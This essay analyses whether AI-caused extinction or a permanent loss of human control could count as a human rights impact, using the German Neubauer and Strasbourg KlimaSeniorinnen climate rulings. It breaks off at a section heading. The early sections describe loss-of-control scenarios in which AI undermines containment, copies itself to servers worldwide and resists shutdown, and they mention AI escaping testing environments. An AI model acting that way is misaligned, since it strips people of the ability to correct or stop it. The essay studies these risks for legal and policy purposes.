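# Climate judgments on future burdens, and whether AI extinction or loss of control can be treated as a rights impact

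## What is being compared, and what does it mean to call a risk a rights impact?

Human rights are entitlements that every person holds simply as a person, and states have committed to honour them in treaties and constitutions. Lawyers mostly invoke them over harm that someone has already suffered, but in two climate cases, European courts derived a present duty from burdens that lay largely in the future. In *Neubauer*, the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany (2021) held that German climate law infringed the complainants' rights because legislators had put off too much of the work of cutting emissions. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights found in 2024 that Switzerland had done too little to protect people from the effects of warming.

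Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question. In *HRC63*, his opening statement to the Human Rights Council's September session, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk (2026) said he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". Reuters put the remark in its headline, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). Türk called for agreed red lines among the countries that host AI and for independent verification. He then said that governments "also" needed to consider the "human rights impacts" of AI, and listed employment, democracy and the environment. He did not apply that term to the existential risk. A speech is not a legal opinion, and Türk may not have intended the distinction. Still, whether extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI counts as a rights impact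 is an open question, and the climate judgments are an obvious place to look for an answer.

### Two different harms

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems, whether or not anyone dies.

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A fault that locked engineers out of one model for an afternoon might meet that definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by a team with advisers from more than 30 countries, has a stricter definition,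 in which systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Any comparison with climate change needs cases where control is permanently lost, because much of the climate reasoning depends on harm being irreversible.

Human extinction and loss of control over AI are different harms, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a group uses an AI system to design a pathogen and releases it, killing everyone. The system stayed under its users' control, but no rights holders are left. Now suppose that the AI systems running a continent's power grids and payment networks copy themselves to servers around the world, and every attempt to switch them off fails. People go on working, eating and voting, but their votes no longer change what the systems do. Nobody has died, and everyone still holds all their rights on paper.

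Loss of control can also lead to extinction. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts give credence to loss-of-control outcomes as severe as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others think such outcomes implausible because they expect either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), scenarios in which people cannot regain control will not always end in extinction and may instead end in the lasting marginalisation of humanity.

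Bengio and colleagues also separate active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting. The active kind requires systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting in which humans have given them access and opportunity. The last condition is legally relevant because it consists of human decisions that a state could regulate. In February 2026 the same team judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell well short of what loss of control would require. By September Türk was warning of AI that "escapes its testing environment".

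The word "existential", which Türk used, blurs the distinction between extinction and loss of control. Augustine Akah, in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), defines an existential risk as a hypothetical event that could cause human extinction or permanently and severely collapse civilisation, which covers both harms. A court would probably have to treat them separately, because people lose different things when they are killed than when they are disempowered.

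### How human rights duties work

*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), the UN human rights office's guide to the rules for business, lists three duties that states owe: to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. A state respects rights by not interfering with them, protects them by guarding people against abuse by others, including companies, and fulfils them by taking positive steps so that people can enjoy them. A government would face a complaint under the duty to respect if its own AI weapon killed civilians, and under the duty to protect if it let a company build a system that killed civilians. The European Court of Human Rights calls the duty to protect a positive obligation. Because private companies build the most capable AI systems, what follows is mostly about the duty to protect.

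The state's duty to respect rights can conflict with its duty to protect them. Calliess (2021), in *Fundamental Rights Protection in Germany*, explains how German constitutional law handles this. When the state itself restricts a freedom, it must show that the measure is suitable for its aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the aim is in fair balance with the freedom lost. When the danger comes from a private person, the state must step in, which means restricting that person's rights. A law that stopped a company from training a dangerous model would protect the public but burden the company, so judges reviewing it would have to consider the rights of both.

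Germany's constitutional court first recognised a legislative duty to protect in a judgment on abortion. It has since found such duties in disputes over nuclear energy, chemical weapons and aircraft noise, so the idea that a constitution obliges the state to protect people from a hazardous technology is decades old. The duty has often required little of the state because, as Calliess points out, the court leaves legislators wide room to weigh competing interests and usually checks only whether they have obviously failed. The court has sometimes applied a stricter test, requiring protection that is effective and based on a careful investigation of the facts. A claim that relies on the duty to protect against AI would probably face the lenient test, though the stricter one is possible.

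Duties also differ in who can enforce them. A subjective right is one that a particular person can enforce in court. An objective duty binds the state without giving any particular person such a right. A constitution may, for example, order the state to preserve the environment without letting individuals sue over a breach. In German doctrine, as Calliess sets it out, a fundamental right has both an objective and a subjective side. It expresses a value that must guide all state action, and it lets the individual demand that the state hold back or, in some cases, act. The distinction matters for extinction because a state might well have an objective duty to prevent everyone's death while no citizen could show that she had a right of her own to make it act.

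Human rights treaties generally bind only the states that ratify them, and the UN office explains that a company's liability therefore depends largely on national law. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011, every company should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding by themselves. Legislators have to turn them into law, as the EU has done for large companies with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD). An argument based on a state's treaty duties therefore needs a further step to apply to an AI developer.

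### What the label would change

The phrase "rights impact" comes from the Guiding Principles. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* says that an action has an adverse impact on human rights if it removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy them. Read literally, this definition clearly covers extinction, which removes every ability of every individual. Loss of control is harder to fit, because one has to name the right whose enjoyment is reduced. The right to vote and other rights to take part in government seem the best candidates, at least in the example of the systems that nobody can switch off.

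The first practical consequence is that duties begin before the harm does. The UN office distinguishes actual impacts, which call for remedy, from potential impacts, which "may occur" and call for prevention or at least mitigation. Ordinary risk assessment weighs severity against likelihood, but for human rights risks the office gives severity more weight and uses probability mainly to decide what to deal with first. Severity depends on how grave the impact is, how many people it affects now or in the future, and whether anyone can restore them to their former position. Extinction would be as severe as possible by all three measures. Remedy would also be impossible, since no one would be left to receive an apology or compensation, so the only duty left would be prevention. However, the definition of a potential impact sets no minimum probability, and a company could reasonably object that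 almost any catastrophe "may occur".

Calling a risk a rights impact can also give somebody a claim. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice already undertake to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. They make this undertaking to the regulator, so if the regulator decides not to act, the matter may end there. A person with a subjective right does not have to wait for the regulator. But this advantage depends on which law applies. The Guiding Principles create no right to sue, and a court that recognises a duty to protect may still defer to the legislature on how to meet it.

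Calling a risk a rights impact makes it harder, though not impossible, to outweigh with benefits. An economist might accept a small chance of catastrophe if the expected gains from AI, in medicine or growth, were large enough. The UN office rules out that trade-off for companies. It says there is no equivalent of a "carbon off-set" for harm to human rights, and a benefit in one area cannot cancel a failure in another. States have more room to balance competing interests, and they have to do so when they protect the public by restricting developers, but they must be able to defend the balance as fair to the people who bear the risk.

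Scholars disagree about how much the word "impact" should cover. Birchall (2019), in *Any Act, Any Harm, To Anyone*, argues that it reaches well beyond violations of law. His example is an investor who buys housing and pushes up rents, which breaks no rule but reduces other people's enjoyment of the right to housing. On that reading, a company that lawfully trains a dangerous model could also have an adverse impact. Surya Deva, whose criticism Birchall reports, accepts that the word is this broad but objects that it devalues human rights by shifting attention away from the breach of an obligation towards identified people. Birchall concedes that the broad reading would be "unworkable" as a hard legal standard, and he values it chiefly as a framework for argument. This makes it difficult to bring in extinction through the definition alone. A definition broad enough to include extinction also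 includes rising rents, and judges are unlikely to enforce a category without limits. The climate judgments are attractive partly because they set conditions that a future harm had to meet before it counted.

### The analogy, step by step

No published work appears to carry those conditions over in full from climate change to AI. Christoph Herrler, in the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, comes close by proposing the language of human rights for existential risks to future generations, but his main example is climate change and the obligation he defends is a moral one. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, based on what the courts accepted about climate change and on inference about AI.

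1. A burden will fall in the future on something that human rights protect. Warming threatens life and health, and steep emission cuts made late would restrict ordinary freedoms. Extinction would end every life, and a loss of control would leave people without a say over systems on which they depend.
2. Present conduct fixes that burden. Each tonne of CO2 uses up part of the carbon budget, the total that humanity can still emit if warming is to stay below a chosen limit. The matching claim for AI is that decisions taken now, about which systems to build and what access to give them, settle whether anyone can stop such systems later.
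3. Nobody can reverse the burden once it has arrived. Emitted CO2 warms the planet for centuries. Extinction is final by definition, and a loss of control counts here only if control cannot be regained.
4. The burden falls on identifiable holders of rights, such as the young complainants in Germany or the older Swiss women after whom *KlimaSeniorinnen* is named. For AI the holders would be people alive today, and perhaps people not yet born.
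5. The evidence for the burden is good enough for a court to rely on. Climate litigants could point to a broad scientific consensus, whereas experts on AI disagree about whether the catastrophe is possible at all.
6. The state therefore owes those people a duty now, and companies owe one too wherever legislation passes it on to them.

Each step must hold for the conclusion to follow in this form, although a failure at the fourth would do less damage than a failure elsewhere. If no identifiable person holds the right, the state may still have an objective duty, but there would be no lawsuit to enforce it. The two harms also raise different problems for the argument. Extinction easily satisfies the first and third steps, but it is hard to say who holds the right, because extinction threatens everyone alike and leaves no one to complain. Loss of control would leave plenty of complainants, but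 it is much less clear which right they would have lost, or when the loss became permanent.

The sections that follow test these steps against the judgments and the law, first for states and then for companies.

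## How did the German Constitutional Court turn future burdens into a present infringement of rights?

The idea that present conduct can lock in a future burden, and that the burden therefore counts in law today, comes from *Neubauer*. Most of the complainants argued that Germany was failing in its duty to protect them from a warming climate. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected that argument in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021, paragraphs 143 to 181). It accepted their argument from freedom, which concerned the restrictions that the state would later have to impose on them to stop the warming (paragraphs 182 to 265).

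### The Act and its challengers

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed the Federal Climate Change Act in December 2019. The Act was based on the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which states undertook to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and preferably to 1.5°C, and on Germany's promise to reach greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050. It required emissions to fall at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits for six sectors up to that date. Transport, for instance, could emit 150 million tonnes in 2020 and 95 million in 2030.

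The Act contained no figures for the years after 2030 apart from the 2050 goal. It instructed the government to issue an ordinance (a rule that ministers make under powers from parliament) in 2025, setting yearly emission amounts that would fall over some period after 2030. The Bundestag had to consent, but its consent was assumed if it had not considered the ordinance within six sitting weeks.

The court decided four complaints together. Eleven people in Germany and two environmental associations brought one in 2018, before the Act existed, over the state's inaction. Ten German minors brought another. Nine people from the German islands and coast, most of them adolescents or young adults, brought a third, and fifteen people in Bangladesh and Nepal brought the fourth.

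The judges first had to decide whether burdens after 2030 affected the complainants at all, because German law requires them to show that a law presently, individually and directly affects their own rights. They held that a law can already conflict with the constitution if it endangers rights only later, especially if nobody can correct the course of events once it has begun. It also made no difference that the burden would fall on practically everyone in the country, because German law does not require complainants to suffer more than other people. This would help a claim about extinction, which threatens everyone. The associations had no standing, because the constitution does not let anyone sue as an "advocate of nature".

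All eight judges agreed on the result. They declared two provisions of the Act incompatible with fundamental rights, but only because the Act lacked adequate rules for continuing emission reductions from 2031. They rejected everything else, including the whole complaint from Bangladesh and Nepal.

### Why the duty to protect was not enough

Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees life and physical integrity. The Federal Constitutional Court readily found that this guarantee obliges the state to protect people against the risks of climate change, even before anyone has suffered harm and even though Germany cannot stop warming alone. A breach was harder to show. Because a duty to protect does not specify what the state must do, the court applied its usual lenient test, under which there is a breach only if the legislature has taken no precautions at all, if its measures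 are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the goal, or if they fall significantly short of it (para. 152).

The legislature had clearly taken some action. The Act aimed at climate neutrality, and the court would have considered a strategy that cut emissions without that aim manifestly unsuitable, because the planet keeps warming as long as the concentration of greenhouse gases keeps rising. The Act also did not let climate change run its course and rely on adaptation alone, which the court would have considered completely inadequate. Adaptation includes measures such as raising dykes or redesigning cities so that fresh air can cool them.

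Whether the measures fell significantly short was a closer question, and the complainants made three arguments. First, they said the Paris target was too weak, because the risk of crossing tipping points, thresholds beyond which parts of the Earth system change abruptly and often irreversibly, grows markedly above 1.5°C. The judges replied that scientists can compare the consequences of 1.5°C and 2°C, but that deciding how much warming to accept is a value judgment, and that the scientific uncertainty left the legislature room to make it. Second, the complainants said a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 would not meet even the Paris target. The judges partly agreed, noting that the figure dated from 2010, when the government had presumably been aiming only at 2°C. Third, the complainants cited studies projecting that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51% or 52%. The judges answered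 that Germany could still make up the difference before 2030.

The possibility of adaptation was a major reason the court did not find against the legislature on this point. Even if the Act set a path towards 2°C of warming, the judges could not rule out that dykes, better urban planning and similar measures would keep people in Germany sufficiently safe. A government defending weak rules on AI could not use this argument for extinction, because nobody can adapt to it, but it could still claim the leeway that courts allow when the science is uncertain.

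The claim based on the duty to protect property failed for the same reasons. The court did not decide whether Germany owed any duty to the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal. Any such duty would differ from the one owed to people in Germany, because Germany cannot build dykes or resettle farmers in another country. The court would then not ask whether the measures fell significantly short, because that requires assessing emission cuts and adaptation together. Some complainants also claimed a right to an ecological minimum standard of living. The court left open how far such a right exists, because the Act would not have violated it in any case.

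### How emissions allowed now restrict freedom later

The argument from freedom begins with the observation that nearly everything people do emits CO2, directly or indirectly, including building a house or wearing clothes. The Basic Law protects all of these activities, either through a specific right or through the general freedom of action in Article 2(1). A rule that forbids emissions therefore restricts freedom, and the state has to justify it.

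Three further premises connect the emissions of the 2020s with restrictions after 2030. First, each tonne of CO2 adds to warming more or less permanently, because CO2 does not leave the atmosphere naturally on any timescale that matters to people and no one yet knows how to remove it on a large scale. Second, Article 20a of the Basic Law requires the state to preserve the natural conditions that life depends on, in part for the sake of people who will live later. The court read this as an obligation to reach climate neutrality, and it held that the legislature had made the obligation specific by writing the Paris target into the Act. Third, it follows from the first two premises that if warming must stop at a certain temperature, the remaining carbon budget is finite, and every tonne that the law permits today leaves less for later.

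Suppose that the Bundestag lets factories and cars emit large amounts of CO2 until 2030, and that a commuter in 2035 is banned from driving her petrol car. The parliament of 2035 will have passed the ban, but the constitution will have given it little choice, because the earlier parliament let people use up most of the carbon budget. The Federal Constitutional Court called this an "advance interference-like effect". It stressed that the effect is legal as well as factual, because as emissions use up the budget, the constitution itself makes it ever more urgent to prohibit what people could previously do.

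How much freedom the commuter loses depends on how much time society has had to prepare. A ban on petrol cars barely restricts her if a CO2-neutral transport system already exists, but without one she may lose her job. Generous limits in the 2020s use up the budget and also weaken the incentive to develop the alternatives that would make the end of the budget bearable.

The judges concluded that fundamental rights are intertemporal guarantees of freedom. They protect a person's freedom over the course of her life, and so they protect her against a law that leaves nearly all emissions cuts until later. On this view, the relevant harm is the future restriction of her freedom. Heatwaves and floods matter because they are why the constitution will require that restriction. The argument therefore depends on both a future legal obligation and an irreversible physical process.

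This construction also gave individuals a way to raise Article 20a in court. The article is an objective duty, so no one can sue over a breach of it alone. But any interference with freedom must comply with the rest of the constitution, including Article 20a. By invoking their own freedom, the complainants could make the judges examine whether the Act met the constitutional obligation to protect the climate, which meant comparing a temperature limit with the Act's table of emissions.

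### The carbon budget arithmetic

The conversion, in paragraphs 215 to 237, relies on a roughly linear relationship between the total CO2 that humanity has emitted and the rise in temperature. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had estimated that the world could emit 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2 from 2018 onwards for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying within 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a panel of experts that advises the government, chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population. That left the country 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards.

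The judges set this figure against the amounts in the Act.

| Quantity | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| Germany's remaining CO2 budget from 2020 (1.75°C, 67% chance) | 6.7 |
| All greenhouse gases that the Act allowed from 2020 to 2030 | about 7 |
| The CO2 within that amount, at 88% of the total | a little over 6 |
| CO2 left for the time after 2030 | less than 1 |

The court estimated that the CO2 budget remaining after 2030 would last barely a year at the emissions expected in 2031. The Act's table gave figures for the energy sector only for 2020, 2022 and 2030, so the judges used rounded totals. If the missing years are filled in along a straight line, total emissions come to about 7.4 gigatonnes, of which almost 6.6 are CO2. That would leave between 0.1 and 0.2 gigatonnes of the budget, enough for about four months. None of these figures includes land use, forestry, or Germany's share of international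 aviation and shipping. Two of the complaints were based on a stricter budget of 3.465 gigatonnes, which the emissions allowed by the Act would have used up by about 2025.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that Germany would almost certainly exceed the 6.7 gigatonnes, since the country could not realistically become climate neutral within months of 2030. Yet the Court did not find a breach of Article 20a, mainly because the budget was too uncertain to serve as an exact legal limit. The IPCC put the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions at 400 gigatonnes in either direction, almost as much as the budget for 1.5°C. Other unknowns, such as the extent of past warming, could shift the figure by another 250 gigatonnes. Dividing the global budget among countries also required choices that science cannot make. The legal target was also a range, and a country aiming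 for something between 1.75°C and 2°C could conceivably stay within its budget. In addition, the emissions the Act allowed, which it specified only up to 2030, would nearly use up the 6.7 gigatonnes but not exceed them.

The legislature still had to consider the estimates despite their uncertainty. The court pointed out that the true budget might just as well be smaller than the Council's figure, and it held that lawmakers must take account of sufficiently reliable indications of serious or irreversible harm.

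The court found the carbon budget too uncertain to prove a breach of Article 20a, but certain enough to prove a breach of the complainants' freedom. To find a breach of Article 20a, the judges would have had to say that the legislature had exceeded a limit, and for that they needed to know what the limit was. For the freedom claim, they needed to find only that the budget might well run out soon after 2030 and that the Act contained too little to soften the consequences, which they could do without knowing the budget's exact size.

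### Proportionality over time

The Federal Constitutional Court applied the proportionality test, which normally weighs a restriction against its aim, to the distribution of burdens over time. It held that one generation may not use up large parts of the carbon budget while bearing a small share of the effort to reduce emissions, if this leaves the next generation with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom.

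Whether a burden is proportionate can depend on when a court assesses it. As warming advances, the obligation to protect the climate gains weight against other interests, so a court in 2035 might well find even a severe restriction proportionate. A complainant who waited until then would probably lose, even though the restriction was severe only because of the legislature's decisions in 2019. The judges therefore assessed the proportionality of the future burden at the time of their ruling, "while it is still possible to change course".

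The judges could not say whether the burden would become unreasonable. They relied instead on a principle that goes back to the court's 1978 decision on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. Under that principle, when legislation accepts a risk of significant harm to fundamental rights, the constitution may require lawmakers to keep that risk to a minimum. So the reasoning was available for hazardous technology before anyone applied it to the climate.

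As a precaution, the judges required the legislature to plan emissions cuts early. If it announces early that transport will have only a small emissions allowance from a certain year, manufacturers have a reason to develop alternatives, and people can take the change into account when they choose where to live and work. When that year arrives, the state can reduce the allowance without greatly reducing anybody's freedom. The legislature does not have to set every figure up to 2050, since nobody can predict technology that far ahead, but its targets must come early enough, reach far enough into the future and be detailed enough to guide investment.

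By this standard, the Act's single instruction for the period after 2030 was deficient. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), summarizes the reasons. The Act required the government to draw up a new plan only once, in 2025, and set no rule for when further plans should follow or how many years they should cover. Even 2025 might be too late for industries that had to change after 2030. The judges also objected that ministers would decide how much the country could emit. They held that a matter with such consequences for freedom belongs in an Act of parliament, because parliament debates in public and the opposition can take part, and that the Bundestag's consent to an ordinance, tacit or otherwise, could not replace this process.

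The order gave the legislature until 31 December 2022 to enact rules on reductions after 2030. The existing amounts stayed in force, and the judges did not prescribe a percentage for any year. The legislature lost because it had no adequate plan for the period after 2030, but the court left its contested 55% target in place.

### What the legislature did, and later rulings

The government reacted quickly, and an amended Act was in force by August 2021, according to Greipl and Hugo in *Was ist vom "historischen" Klima-Beschluss geblieben?*, a review by the broadcaster ZDF five years on. The Act raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The legislature did more than the court had asked, since the order did not require a stricter target for 2030.

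In 2024 a different governing coalition loosened the Act. Individual sectors no longer have binding targets, and only total emissions count, so progress in electricity generation can offset stagnation in transport. The Solarenergie-Förderverein Deutschland, a solar energy association that has challenged the changes, lists others in a brief to the court, SFV (2026). For example, individual ministries are no longer responsible for their sectors, and the government's duty to correct its course now depends on projections over two years.

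In September 2024 five environmental associations and more than 54,000 individuals lodged complaints against the amendment. One complaint, as listed by the Bundestag, relies on both the intertemporal guarantee of freedom and the right to life, an argument that failed in 2021. *Umweltverbände kritisieren Stellungnahme zu Klima-Verfassungsbeschwerden*, the complainants' own partisan account on Presseportal, reports that the government considers the amendment constitutional, and that the Advisory Council on the Environment told the court that the changes had made the climate targets harder to reach. The dispute seems to be more about law than facts, since Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), who represent some of the complainants, noted in March that the government had not contested the facts they had presented. The complaints were still pending in July 2026, when lawyers filed a further brief, published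 by Germanwatch (2026), about a new law on heating in buildings.

More complaints followed in November. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026) reported that Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland (BUND), one of the two associations that the court had turned away in 2021, was challenging three laws. They concern the heating rules, subsidies for new gas power plants and the underground storage of CO2, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nicht mit dem Klimaschutz vereinbar* (2026). BUND's director argued that the laws would tie industry to oil and gas well beyond 2045. This is a variation on the advance effect, which in 2021 came from the shrinking budget and here would come partly from long-lived infrastructure.

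The court has since limited the doctrine. In an order of 18 January 2022, it refused to hear complaints by young people against several of Germany's federal states over missing or weak climate laws, because no state legislature had an identifiable emissions budget of its own. Without a budget, a state's present inaction could not determine later restrictions in the way the federal Act had. Any argument for extending the advance effect to another field has to address this order, because few harms involve a limited quantity that people can use up.

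In January 2026 the court rejected a student's challenge to the 2025 pension package. He had argued that he was paying contributions with no prospect of equivalent benefits. According to Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026) ("No intertemporal guarantee of freedom for the welfare state"), the judges clarified the court's 2021 criteria without abandoning them. The decision at least counters the fear that anyone could use the doctrine against any policy that imposes future burdens.

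Ordinary legislation has since given climate claimants a stronger legal basis than the constitution. On 29 January 2026 the Federal Administrative Court held that a claimant could demand additional measures in the government's climate programme so that Germany meets its 2030 target (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2026). That right depends on the Act, which the legislature can change. How far the legislature may weaken climate law is still a constitutional question. The Bundestag's research service derives several limits from the 2021 order, including a duty to improve inadequate rules and a bar on unjustified backsliding (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026).

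### Who the freedom argument leaves out

Legal scholars have objected that the argument from freedom protects only people who are already alive. A ten-year-old in 2021 could expect to live through the restrictions of the 2030s and 2040s, so she could bring a complaint about them. Someone who will be born in 2060 has no fundamental rights yet under German law, as the court confirmed, and the state has only an objective duty toward her. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument either, because German restrictions after 2030 would never apply to them, although the court acknowledged that warming exposes them to particular danger.

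A defender of the order can reply that the living complainants' case also served the interests of later generations. Once the complainants had invoked their own freedom, the Federal Constitutional Court had to test the Act against Article 20a, which exists partly for the benefit of people not yet born. The two groups' interests also overlap for several decades, since a plan that leads to climate neutrality during a child's lifetime leaves more room for everyone born afterwards. But if the ice sheets melt over many centuries, the worst consequences will fall on people born after everyone now living has died, and no one alive can claim that those consequences will restrict her own freedom. The reply also does not help people abroad. For them, the court referred to Germany's possible responsibility in politics and international law, which they cannot enforce by constitutional complaint.

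The advance effect depends on the climate target, because the argument counts future restrictions as the harm. This would be another weakness if the legislature could cure the infringement by giving up the target. But the order requires the legislature to justify a weaker target under Article 20a, unless new research shows warming to be less harmful than scientists now fear, and to make any change openly.

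The other main criticism is that the court avoided deciding Germany's fair share. The Advisory Council allocated the global budget by current population. Germany has 1.1% of the world's people but produces almost 2% of annual emissions and has produced 4.6% of all emissions to date. A method that counted past emissions would have given it much less than 6.7 gigatonnes, making it harder to excuse the Act's overshoot as within the margin of error. The judges acknowledged other methods were possible and said Article 20a does not prescribe one. They added that Germany may not choose its share arbitrarily, and that its choice must strengthen other states' trust in its willingness to act.

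In the court's defence, the infringement it found did not depend on Germany's exact share of the world's carbon budget. With a smaller budget, the restrictions after 2030 would be harsher and the lack of a plan more serious. With a budget several gigatonnes larger, the judges thought, a transition that respected freedom would still be possible, but only if it began in good time. The freedom argument is still awkward here, because the larger the share Germany claims for itself, the milder its own future restrictions will be and the weaker its citizens' complaint. Other countries would then have to cut more or the planet would warm further, and the people who bore that burden could not bring the kind of claim that succeeded in 2021.

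## How did the European Court of Human Rights find that Switzerland had violated rights?

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (application 53600/20), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had not done enough to protect older women from a warming climate. The complaint was about heat, whereas *Neubauer*, decided three years earlier, was about the freedoms people would lose once emissions had to stop. The Court hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, and a Grand Chamber of 17 judges, its largest formation, decided this one on 9 April 2024. Sixteen judges found a violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, and all 17 found a violation of Article 6, which includes the right of access to a court.

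The Grand Chamber ruled on three climate complaints that day and declared all but the Swiss one inadmissible, as Seghers (2024) notes in *Scientific complexity and judicial legitimacy*. In *Duarte Agostinho*, young people living in Portugal had sued Portugal and 32 other states. The Court refused to extend the other states' duties to people outside their territory, so people abroad are in much the same position in Strasbourg as the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal were in Germany.

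### The applicants and the Swiss courts

The association KlimaSeniorinnen ("climate seniors") has more than 2,000 members, all women living in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. Four members, born between 1931 and 1942, applied to the Court alongside it. One wore a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015. She died during the proceedings, and her son continued in her place. Another said that the temperature determined how she lived between May and September. The third had asthma and a chronic lung disease that worsened in the heat. The fourth also had asthma, but no heatwave had ever led her to see a doctor.

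In November 2016 the women asked the Swiss government and three of its agencies to stop what they regarded as unlawful inaction. They wanted emissions at least 25% below the 1990 level by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. The environment department rejected the request because the women lacked standing, and two courts upheld the decision. The Federal Supreme Court considered that climate change did not affect the women intensely enough, that they were litigating in the general interest, and that there was still some time before warming reached the critical limit. No Swiss authority examined whether the country's climate policy was adequate.

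Because of this history, the Court found a violation of Article 6. The Convention does not entitle anyone to have a court order parliament to legislate, so the Court set aside the demands for stricter targets. But the association had also complained that the authorities were not carrying out the existing law, and the Swiss courts should have heard that complaint. They had not looked properly at the scientific evidence before deciding that there was still time to limit warming, and they never decided whether the association could sue (paras 633 to 636).

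### Why the Court wrote new tests

The Court had decided many pollution cases, typically involving an identifiable source, such as a steelworks, and identifiable people living nearby. It held that it could not simply apply the rules from those cases to climate change (para. 422). Greenhouse gases come from countless sources, most of them ordinary activities such as heating and farming. CO2 is not toxic at normal concentrations, and it harms people only through a long chain of effects that crosses borders.

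That reasoning makes it risky to quote the new tests as general law on future catastrophes. The Court designed them around features of climate change, and advanced AI shares only some of those features. A few companies build the most capable systems, so a regulator could act at the source, as in the older pollution cases. But the people at risk could be anywhere, as with warming. A judge hearing an AI case might reasonably start from either the pollution cases or the climate tests.

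The Convention allows a complaint only from a victim, meaning someone whom the alleged violation affects. It does not permit an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that someone brings in the public interest without being personally affected. The violation must normally have happened already, and the Court accepts a risk of future violation as grounds for a complaint only in highly exceptional circumstances (para. 470).

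Climate change makes this rule hard to apply because it puts practically everyone at some risk. If everyone at risk counted as a victim, anyone could ask judges to rewrite national climate policy, but if hardly anyone did, even an obvious government failure might never come before the Court (para. 484). The Court therefore made the test for individuals very strict and gave associations a separate route.

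An individual must both face a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate (para. 487). The Court called this threshold "especially high", and all seventeen judges agreed that the four women did not reach it. Belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. The Court accepted that heatwaves had reduced the quality of life of some of them, but it found that none had a critical condition that could not be relieved by the adaptation measures available in Switzerland or by reasonable precautions of her own (para. 533).

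An association may bring a complaint if it is lawfully established or has standing in the country, if its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people there, and if it is genuinely qualified and representative (para. 502). It need not show that any of its members would pass the test for individual applicants. The Court reasoned that climate cases are expensive and technically complex, and it drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to courts. The association acts on behalf of people whose health is at stake, and the Court did not treat it as a victim itself under Article 8 because an association has no health to lose.

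The result was the opposite of the one in the German case *Neubauer*, where the young individuals could sue but the associations could not. In German law, individuals can also sue even if a burden falls on everyone, whereas the Strasbourg court made its test for individuals so strict because climate change affects everyone. Under that test, the more evenly a danger is spread, the harder it is for one person to show that she needs protection of her own. This would be hardest with extinction, which would affect everyone.

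### Causation when every country emits

Switzerland argued that its share of global emissions was small and that climate change needed action by all states together. The Court separated four questions about causation that such arguments tend to run together (para. 425):

- whether emissions change the climate;
- whether a changing climate affects the enjoyment of human rights;
- whether a particular state's failure harms, or endangers, a particular person or group;
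- how much of the responsibility belongs to one state when many have contributed.

The Court answered the first two questions from IPCC reports, which neither Switzerland nor the intervening governments had disputed. On the third, it conceded that the link between one country's omissions and harm to someone living there is "more tenuous and indirect" than in a local pollution case, so it did not require proof that the harm would not have occurred without the omission (para. 439).

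On causation, the Court applied a principle it had developed outside environmental law. A claimant does not have to prove that she would have escaped harm "but for" the state's failure. It is enough that reasonable measures the authorities did not take could have had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm" (para. 444). Swiss law could not prevent a heatwave in Geneva, but cutting Swiss emissions lowers the risk slightly, and each state is responsible for its own share whatever other states do.

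This may be the easiest part of the judgment to apply to AI, because it does not depend on atmospheric physics. A government that hosts one of several leading developers could not excuse itself merely by pointing to laboratories elsewhere. The claimant would still have to show that regulating one developer had a real prospect of reducing the danger, which is less obvious than it is for emissions. Every tonne of CO2 that Switzerland does not emit helps slightly, but a dangerous system that one country forbids may appear in another a few months later, in which case the ban may have achieved only a delay.

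### Private life instead of the right to life

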